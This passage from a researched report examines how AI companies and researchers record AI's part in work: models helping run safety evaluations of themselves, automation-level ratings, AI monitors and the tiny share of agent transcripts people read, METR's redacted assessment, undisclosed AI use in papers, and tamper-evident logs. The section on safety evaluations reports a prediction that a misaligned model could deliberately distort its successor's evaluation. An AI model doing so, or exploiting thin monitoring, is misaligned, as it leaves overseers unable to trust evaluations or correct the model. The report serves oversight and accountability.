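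European medicines regulators proposed a more cautious approach in July 2025. Their draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules would keep language models out of critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers would give up some useful tools as a result. The draft does allow simpler models, but a company that tests one less because a person makes the final decision would have to keep records showing that the person's review took place.

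Auditors could make a smaller change without waiting for a new standard. They could state in the working paper, beside the preparer's name, what only the tool had examined. In File A, that line would read "about 700 contracts, read by version 3.1 and by no person", so an inspector would know where to start checking.

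## How do AI companies report the AI's part in their own safety evaluations?

AI companies may use a model to help test that same model or its successor, and the results help them decide whether to release the model being tested. By contrast, an auditor's contract-reading tool has no connection with the company whose accounts it helps to check.

The model may write the test tasks, run them, mark the answers or summarise the results for the people who decide. An ordinary mistake at any of these points could make a dangerous model look safe. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, might introduce such an error deliberately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that such a model could distort the evaluation of its successor, which the company would then trust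 with more of the work. This is a prediction, but the report notes that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

Published test scores don't show how much of the safety evaluation work a model did. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of AI research in general that benchmarks measure a model's abilities, but only evidence from inside the companies can show how much AI speeds up their work.

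### What system cards and risk reports disclose

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that the model had helped to debug its own evaluation. The company also warned that teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity" (quoted in Pistillo et al.).

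Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this, but the statement is general. Suppose Claude repaired a script that had been recording some answers as blank. An outside critic would want to know which test used the script, and whether an engineer compared the scores before and after the repair.

A company also risks circular reasoning if it trusts a model's help because the model passed alignment tests that the same model helped to run. The test results are then weaker evidence than they look. Using an older model or another company's assistant would reduce the problem, though models from different companies also share some errors.

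Pistillo and colleagues report, based on system cards and other publications from OpenAI and Anthropic, that AI agents generate data and environments for testing models, then summarise, filter and analyse the findings. They add that a system card covers a single model at its public release, so it doesn't explain how a company divides its research between people and AI.

Anthropic's risk reports are broader, but they go out of date quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the February 2026 report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its claims didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which had its own system card by April. METR also doubted the report's survey evidence, because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are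 hard to get.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that people read roughly 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, after AI had filtered and summarised the material. In a passage quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, it also acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Outsiders can therefore see where the evidence is thin. OpenAI likewise lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

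### A scale for how much the AI did

A company could give more precise information by rating each task. Epoch AI made its list of AI research tasks because O\*NET, the standard catalogue of US occupations, describes a computer scientist's work too broadly to show what AI has taken over. The list has six categories that follow the research cycle, such as "run", which includes monitoring training runs and keeping computer clusters working. Epoch tried to list two parts of a task separately when AI seemed likely to take them over at very different times.

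Anthropic and Apollo label Epoch's ratings AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical example of grading the answers in a safety test.

| Level | Epoch's description, shortened | Marking the answers |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | Experts mark every answer |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally convenient | An expert asks a model to explain a technical term |
| AL2 | AI assists with parts of the task, and a person reviews everything | A model highlights suspicious passages, and an expert marks every answer |
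| AL3 | AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | A model marks in batches, and an expert settles the doubtful answers and combines the results |
| AL4 | AI leads from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves | A model marks everything and reports a total, and an expert samples the marks and approves |
| AL5 | AI works with little or no human involvement | A model marks everything, and the total goes straight into the report |

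The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is the hardest to apply. An expert who settles 30 doubtful answers out of 400 is making real decisions, but the model selected which answers to treat as doubtful, so two careful raters could classify the case differently.

### Claude's part in rating Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published ratings of its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

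By August, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It compiled about 15,000 tasks from them and arranged the tasks in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

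Using records from the time is better than asking staff months later, but the records leave out whatever nobody wrote down. If a researcher works out a plan in her head and then types one line to Claude, the files could make it look as though Claude led the planning. They could also make Claude's plan look like hers if she rewrites it in a Slack message under her own name.

The separate grader is a sensible precaution, since a model that had investigated a task might endorse its own account. It is still a weak check, because two models from one developer may make the same mistakes. If the investigator wrongly concluded from an agent's confident message that the work was finished, the grader might well do the same. The most informative check would be to measure how often people who had done a task agreed with the grader's rating.

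Anthropic could also have reasons to prefer a high or a low number. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown days earlier. A high number would support that call and advertise Claude, while a low one would reassure regulators. The company said it aimed to narrow the gap between what AI developers know and what the public knows.

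The rise from 1% to 26% also depends on where the AL4 boundary is set. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in February and just above it in August, the figure would rise by 25 percentage points even though each task had changed only a little. Publishing the share of tasks at every level for both months would show whether this happened.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI uses the same task list to report how often its agents succeed, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but it doesn't report automation levels. It has also reported using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, which measures how much work the AI did but not who directed it.

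### How much agent activity do people review?

Anthropic's oversight figures come from two kinds of AI monitor. One checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. In August 2026, it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reports. The other examines transcripts of completed work. It flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to people.

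Anthropic didn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimated it from the company's statement that the monitor flags one or two in every thousand:

total transcripts = flagged transcripts / share flagged

| | If 2 in 1,000 are flagged | If 1 in 1,000 is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total transcripts a week | 100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million | 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million |
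| Share that people read | 50 / 50 million = 0.0001% | 50 / 100 million = 0.00005% |

People read between one in a million and one in two million. Elsewhere in their report, Pistillo and colleagues use the more cautious figure of less than 0.01%.

The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and only dedicated safety review. It excludes engineers reading an agent's code before using it, so people may see far more than one part in a million of the agents' work. But engineers checking code for ordinary bugs may not be looking for signs of misalignment.

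Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts could be enough if the monitor reliably ranked the worst cases highest. The 50 transcripts can't establish that, because they provide little evidence about the millions the monitor passed over. Even if people read 50 randomly chosen transcripts and found no problems, up to about 6% of all transcripts could still contain one, at 95% confidence. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers behind these monitors perform. They recommend seeded-flaw tests, which plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

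AI agents can produce more text than people can read. When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, about 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (small pieces of text). Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all full-time.

OpenAI escalated an estimated 0.001 to 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions for review, a range inferred from the company's own reporting. That is 10 to 200 times the estimate for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful. The companies measured different activities, and a firm could raise its percentage by combining many short sessions into fewer long ones.

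Speed matters as well as coverage. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report each of these delays. They also calculate that reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident at 50 a week would take people almost two years, though they accept that staff could probably work faster in an emergency.

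### How a total can hide a line of research

Anthropic's 26% is an average over all its research, so readers can't tell from it whether Claude leads a small part of every line of research or all of one line. The table shows two invented companies, each with four lines of research and five tasks per line.

| Line of research | Tasks AI leads at Company A | Tasks AI leads at Company B |
|---|---|---|
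| Safety tests | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Training data | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Faster code | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New model designs | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Both companies could truthfully report that AI leads 25% of their work. But at Company A, AI leads every step of the safety tests, from choosing the tasks to interpreting the scores. A mistake in the first step could pass through the other four without any person working closely enough to notice it. People still supervise and approve the work, as AL4 specifies, but they may see only the output of each step.

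Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish a level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. This would require a fuller list of tasks than Epoch's, which includes deciding which experiment to run next but has no entry for a safety decision such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. For a safety evaluation, a company could rate the same seven steps that the Heron record covers.

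### What companies might have to report

AI companies currently choose what to disclose about this, and when. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a common standard. Companies would report to the government in confidence, or include the information in the safety documents that California and New York already require. Among other things, they would disclose:

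| Subject | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | Automation levels by category, and any line of research that AI leads throughout |
| Agents' freedom to act | Computing power that agents can spend on experiments without permission, and their access to training runs and evaluations |
| Human review | Time from an agent's action to the flag, the review and the remedy, with results of seeded-flaw tests |
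| Reserved decisions | Decisions that only people may authorise, and any that an AI made anyway |

The list of decisions reserved for people may be the most useful item, and it would be easy to produce. Senior staff still make the major release decisions. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", but it hasn't specified which ones. Without a list, an outsider who learned that an agent had approved a change to a safety test couldn't tell whether that broke a rule. A person's formal approval may not mean much, though, since analysts in an earlier experiment usually followed an agent's hidden preference.

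In November 2026, the California Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report automation levels, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Such a requirement would prevent a company from publishing the figures one year and dropping them the next.

Requiring companies to report these figures would also give them a reason to adjust the numbers. A firm that wanted to report fewer tasks at AL4 could have an employee make one minor choice in each and call the result collaboration. A shared rubric would help, as would letting outsiders grade a sample of tasks, which could be part of the independent examination that Pistillo and colleagues call for. Apollo may have an interest in the proposal, since it has tested AI monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI and might do more such work under a new standard. That is a good reason for the government to choose the examiners,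 but not a reason to dismiss the proposal.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

The most extensive outside assessment so far took place at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. The team examined staffing data, employee surveys, training compute and internal test results, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

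METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. These results suggest AI's growing part in the research has real effects, but they don't show which safety tests Claude wrote or marked.

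Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, particularly if faster progress is dangerous, but readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

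METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is much better than a report that looks complete when it isn't. Still, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

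METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would soon slow the acceleration of AI R&D, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggests that Congress demand the full version.

METR's published assessment would fail the experienced-auditor test, because an outside reader can't follow the work from the evidence to the conclusion. Company audit files are confidential too, but the PCAOB's inspectors can open them. A government inspector with similar access to METR's evidence could check its reasoning without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's rivals.

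The terms of access can also change during the work. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through the assessment. The loss was significant because, according to Wheatley, Anthropic describes computing power as one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify.

Even so, METR could disagree with Anthropic in public because the company had given it a private version of the August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July are low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that well-informed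 outsiders held that view.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic plans to add outside checks by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation levels.

Six companies have also made commitments to the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to the following dates:

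| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

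The dates apply to an accord that the companies signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no completed audit a year later.

None of the five commitments covers recording what AI did in a safety evaluation, but an auditor could still ask for such a record. For each test that influenced a release, the company would name the model that wrote the tasks and the model that marked the answers, say whether either was the model under test, and list the transcripts a person had read. If the company couldn't produce this list, the auditor could report that.

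## Why do people leave AI use out, and do stricter rules help?

An outside auditor who asks an AI company which model marked a safety test will get a useful answer only if somebody recorded it. Few studies have measured how often safety teams, judges or officials leave AI use out of their records. Most of the evidence comes from science, where researchers can compare what authors declare with traces of AI in their text.

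### How large is the gap?

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 of these words in 207,111 astronomy preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves) from 2015 to mid-2026. They also found 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used a language model. Roughly,

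share of papers with AI-assisted text = (*R* − 1) / (*D* − 1)

Here *R* is how often the words appear in all papers divided by how often they would appear without AI, and *D* is the same ratio for papers with a declaration. In 2025, *R* was 2.6, and a *D* of about 3.6 gives the 61% that Saad and Ting get from this shortcut. Their full model, which allows for ordinary changes in vocabulary, gives 54%, with a 95% interval of 46 to 62%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers had a declaration, or about one for every 66 papers with a trace of AI.

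Nobody can observe *R* directly, because it depends on how astronomers would write today if language models didn't exist. The estimate is too high if astronomers now write "underscore" because they keep reading it, and too low if authors who didn't declare their AI use removed more of the telltale words than those who did. Assuming that authors who declared AI use use these words twice as heavily as those who used AI without declaring it raises the estimate by 22 percentage points. The lowest figure from any version of the model was 36%.

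The declared rate is uncertain too. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which their software had detected no declaration and found that it had missed none. The software could still have missed declarations in up to 2% of papers, more than twice the rate it found. Even then, with 36% using AI and 2.8% declaring it, the ratio would be about 13 to 1.

This gap doesn't measure rule-breaking, because an author who ran one section through a model to fix the grammar counts as an AI user, and many journals exempt that use from disclosure. The method also misses help with ideas or code, which matters more for a provenance record.

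He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 75,172 articles from many fields published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimated that 40 articles showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. They calculated this ratio by dividing the estimated proportion of AI content by the proportion of papers with a disclosure, so it is too low if many papers each contain a little AI text. It is too high if their search of methods sections and acknowledgements missed separate statements before the references, where many journals ask authors to put them.

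Estimates for medicine differ even more. Kobak (2026) reports in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that 89% of papers contained AI-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. When Saad and Ting applied that method to neutral words such as "galaxy" in astronomy papers, it indicated AI use in 51% of them, because papers had become longer and so were more likely to contain any given word. Their own model still estimates that AI was used in 87% of astronomy papers in the first half of 2026.

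*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a far lower figure for one medical journal, *JAMA Network Open*. A detector flagged 11.2% of the journal's articles as of March 2025, and few articles disclosed AI use, although the journal asks for disclosure. But the detector flagged only 40% of the articles that did disclose AI use. If it missed undisclosed use equally often, the real figure would be about 28%, or slightly less after allowing for false positives.

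Researchers can also ask authors whether they disclose their AI use. Oxford University Press surveyed around 2,600 researchers (Research Agenda, *AI and the research system*, 2026), and nearly half of authors did not acknowledge the extent of their AI use (Times Higher Education, *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals*, 2026). This figure may be too low, because people who hide AI use from a journal may also hide it from a survey. It could be too high if people who worry about disclosure were more likely to reply. Drawing on experience as an astrophysics journal editor, telescoper (2026) writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that even authors who declare AI use tend to understate it.

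### Where more authors declare it

Some fields disclose AI use at much higher rates. Epoch AI tracks acknowledgements of AI use in preprints, and its figures come from *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* and *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (both Abrishami, 2026). De Bie (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026) read every new preprint in two branches of mathematics for a week. Mohapatra and Pruthi (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, 2026) used a language model to extract disclosure statements from papers at two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP.

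| Papers | Date | Share with a declaration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, many fields | Early 2025 | 0.43% | He and Bu |
| Astronomy preprints | 2025 | 0.81% | Saad and Ting |
| Biology preprints | Published October 2026 | 17% | Abrishami |
| Mathematics preprints | August 2026 | 25%, up from 4% in April | Abrishami |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
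| Preprints in two branches of mathematics | September 2026 | 44%, including 4% declaring no AI use | De Bie |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

Epoch counts only the AI use that authors disclose, so its figures are a minimum for actual use. The jump in mathematics could mean that more people used AI, that more of them said so, or both. By Epoch's count, 6% of mathematics preprints in August credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In De Bie's sample, 53 of the 152 papers (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself. His rate may be higher because he read the papers himself, or because he looked at only two branches of mathematics in one week.

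Biologists use language models for literature reviews, writing and coding, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Comparing the 17% of biology preprints that disclose AI use with Kobak's figure of 89% for use suggests that about one in five users discloses it, a far smaller gap than in astronomy. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different papers and years.

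### Unclear rules and extra work

Many researchers don't know what they are supposed to report. In the Oxford survey, 74% were unclear about when to disclose AI use (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. The field's four main societies also have such policies, but none specifies which details a disclosure statement must include.

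Researchers also disagree about when AI use should be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.0, proposing hypotheses 3.5 and finding relevant literature 2.5, but opinions on each varied widely. Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision. An author therefore has to judge how closely she supervised the AI to decide whether to mention it, and she may overestimate her supervision.

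This can lead people to leave out AI use without intending to deceive anyone. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers whose reasons for not disclosing AI use included having decided for themselves that it was appropriate and seeing it as normal.

Evidence on the burden of reporting is weaker and comes mainly from people who work with researchers. Young, in *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?*, points out that someone who submits to three journals in a year may face three different sets of requirements, and may be unable to reconstruct afterwards how they used AI. Young directs a training company that offers its own disclosure framework, but the point about reconstructing AI use agrees with the memory experiments.

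People may leave out AI use because they fear punishment, but this fear has been poorly measured. He and Bu suggest that authors expect stricter scrutiny or biased reviewers, but they didn't test this. Some mathematicians who replied to De Bie refused to name the model they had used. Declaring a translation tool can also reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, so Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding such declarations from reviewers. Courts fine lawyers for invented citations whether or not the lawyers disclosed using AI, so these fines are a poor test of whether fear of punishment discourages disclosure.

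### Does disclosure cost people trust?

The best-known evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. Participants had less trust in professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't. This was true whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and the loss of trust was larger when a third party exposed the AI use. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people also rate AI users as less competent, and that users expect to be rated this way.

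These results create an incentive to stay silent. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs someone an amount of trust *c*, being exposed costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence then costs *p* × *e* on average, so it pays whenever

*p* < *c* / *e*

If exposure does three times as much damage as disclosure, a person who cares only about reputation will hide their AI use unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. Harsher penalties increase the damage from exposure, but they have little effect if the chance of exposure is close to zero. To raise that chance, an institution needs a way to detect undisclosed use, which is a separate technical problem.

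The penalty isn't universal, though. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study of scientific abstracts in which decisions to accept didn't depend on whether AI had written the text. It also cites work on real peer review in which weak papers got lower scores if a detector had found AI text in them, but strong papers did not. Neither result is about authors declaring their own AI use, so both are only indirect evidence.

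In a study by Akpinar and colleagues (2026), which Mohapatra and Pruthi describe, readers who saw no declaration speculated about whether AI had written an abstract. A declaration ended the speculation and increased trust, though abstracts written entirely by AI still got the lowest ratings for trust and quality. As AI use becomes normal, readers may stop assuming that a person did all the work when no AI use is declared, and people would then gain much less by not declaring it.

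More specific disclosure statements might also help. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that readers who learn only that someone used AI may judge the person before they can see how that person checked the output. This explanation is sensible, but Schilke and Reimann found the penalty under several different wordings, so better wording alone may not remove it. An institution could also keep provenance records out of staff appraisals, which would give evaluators less reason to hide a model's help.

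### When an opponent can demand the log

People also have a legal reason to keep sparse records, because in US litigation each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other unless a legal protection applies. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. The work-product rule protects material prepared for litigation.

*United States v. Heppner* (2026) tested both protections. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work on his defence and then sent the results to his lawyers. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan ruled that neither protection applied, because Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' data with others, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if they had.

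A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare the case, and the employer wanted the material. The judge denied the request, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that typing something into it does not amount to showing it to an opponent.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because someone without a lawyer has to prepare their own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction. Neither decision binds other courts. Lawyers' own prompts have stronger protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Judge Martínez-Olguín held that prompts lawyers wrote for a lawsuit were work product. Her standing order tells lawyers to keep their prompts.

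Most provenance records would fall outside both protections, so these disputes may matter less to an institution than they seem to. The Heron team wrote its record to decide on a release, not to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. If a vetted firm later misused Heron, a victim's lawyer could probably demand the entry in which Okafor argued for delay. A company that anticipates this may keep fewer records, although it must preserve relevant logs once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

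Nobody knows how often this fear changes what people record. The clearest example is Axon's choice not to store the first drafts of police reports.

A company could ask its lawyers to direct the AI work and then claim legal privilege over the record, but it might lose that privilege by showing the record to an outside auditor. Legislators could instead protect some safety records from use in lawsuits, as US law does for certain hospital safety reports. People would then have less to fear from keeping honest notes, but someone injured by a bad decision could lose the best evidence of it.

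### Should the rules demand more detail?

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and researchers to treat it as part of the work. He gives an example in his own essay, stating that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, so a sceptical reader knows which facts to check first. Young adds that statements about where to find a study's data were once an extra demand too, and researchers now include them routinely.

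Vague rules also seem to produce vague statements. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examined 80 articles from journals with AI policies and found a disclosure in 14. Eight were too vague to be useful, five described the AI's role in a way nobody could verify, and one gave enough detail to partly reconstruct that role. The study calls this pattern "paper compliance" and proposes traceable records in place of declarations. Its sample was small and favoured articles likely to involve AI, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

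Opponents argue that detailed reporting punishes honest people and leads everyone else to hide their AI use. They would instead hold a named person responsible for the result, however that person produced it. New York's courts do this, and *When disclosure rules are not enough* takes a similar approach by focusing on how people verified and judged the output. The main advantage is that nobody gains by hiding AI use, since the signer is equally responsible either way.

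This works well for errors that anyone can see in the finished document, such as an invented case, but badly for problems the document doesn't show, such as two reviewers relying on the same model or a model version later proving faulty. For those, an institution needs the record as well as the signature.

A third group thinks both sides should start earlier, by asking whether a task should be delegated to AI at all. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* criticises GAIDeT, which produces a standard declaration from a checklist of research tasks that people can delegate to AI. Listing the choice of research method as one of these tasks can make it seem acceptable to delegate that choice before anyone has argued that it is. The piece also calls for researchers to explain why they trust a system they can't inspect, and to consider its wider harms, such as exploited labour and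 environmental damage.

A defender of GAIDeT answered in the comments that the checklist records AI use without approving it, and that ethical debate would remain theoretical without such records. The defender has a point, since critics can't argue against a practice they can't see. But Leiden Madtrics points out a real risk for institutions. A ministry that asks officials to tick "AI assessed the evidence" in effect permits them to let AI do this. It could avoid the problem by first deciding which steps AI may carry out, and asking for a reason whenever someone goes further. No form would satisfy people who object to the technology itself.

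### Do mandatory forms change behaviour?

He and Bu compared journals that had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure, with about 1,500 that didn't mention AI. AI-written text grew at about the same rate in both groups. This is weak evidence against disclosure rules, because most of the policies allow AI and were unlikely to reduce its use. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the articles.

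The data are only weak evidence about honesty. About 70% of the journals had policies, and two thirds of the 76 articles with disclosures appeared in those journals. If the journals with policies also published about 70% of all the articles studied, their policies made little difference to disclosure.

Disclosure rates were far higher at the ICLR and EMNLP conferences than at journals. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI, and EMNLP let them report AI use in a submission checklist. But computer scientists may be more open about AI anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the section and checklist.

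The content of the statements is less reassuring. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, which the surveyed researchers considered hardly worth reporting, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which they considered most important to report. Editing may be much more common. But the figures would also look like this if people readily admitted harmless uses and kept quiet about the others, which would be a milder version of the "underground" problem.

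Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. It says that AI only polished the language and had no part in the ideas or methods. Pangram, an AI detector, classified the statement itself as AI-generated. The statement might be true of many of those papers, but their authors evidently didn't write it to describe their own work.

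Their proposed template would make copying harder. For each of the most important tasks, authors would have to say whether they used AI, didn't use it, or didn't do the task, and describe how they checked the output. Nobody has yet shown that the template makes the answers more honest.

There is even less evidence on "no AI used" declarations. Only six of De Bie's 152 papers had one. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks that AI had not done, but Mohapatra and Pruthi didn't test whether these denials were true. A compulsory declaration would at least give an institution grounds to punish a false denial, as the sworn certificates in Orlando do.

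De Bie came closest to testing whether a direct request works. He wrote individually to every author on all 152 papers, about 300 people, asking them to disclose AI use or say there had been none. He received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated, and several authors promised to add a statement. He didn't report how many kept the promise, and he had no comparison group.

A better test may come soon, because the publisher Springer told De Bie's journal that it would make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Researchers could compare declarations before and after the change, and check the new ones against logs requested from a random sample of authors. An institution that gives its staff managed AI accounts could run an experiment sooner by randomly assigning teams a short or detailed form and comparing their answers with the account logs. Although the logs would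 miss chatbot use on personal phones, they would show which form people filled in more truthfully.

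## Can a record be proved complete and unaltered?

Checking staff declarations against account logs works only if the logs are accurate and complete. Cryptographic tools give good evidence that log entries are unchanged, and partial evidence that they were made at the stated time and came from the named person or system. However, these tools can't establish that no entries are missing.

| Claim | Tool that supports it | What can still go wrong |
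|---|---|---|
| The entries are unchanged | Hash chain or Merkle tree | The log's owner rewrites all of it and no outsider holds an earlier hash |
| People made them when stated | Trusted timestamp | Someone invents a reason later and timestamps it then |
| They came from the named source | Digital signature | Someone else used the key, or the signer copied the text |
| Nothing is missing | A second, independent record | Neither record covers the event |

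### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character code for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A hash stored beside its file gives little protection, because anyone who can change the file can probably replace the hash too.

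In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it. Here is a chain for three steps of the Heron evaluation, with short invented codes:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant marks 3 of 40 tasks as solved | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | Okafor changes the total to 5 | 8c1f | 3ae7 |
| 3 | Holt approves release to vetted firms | 3ae7 | b402 |

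Suppose someone later changes the 5 to a 4, which would put Heron within its limit. The altered entry's hash is 91d6, but the log still shows 3ae7, so a check fails at entry 2. If the forger replaces that hash too, it no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Updating entry 3 to match changes that entry's own hash from b402 to, say, e75a. The forged chain is then consistent, and only someone who had kept b402 would notice the change.

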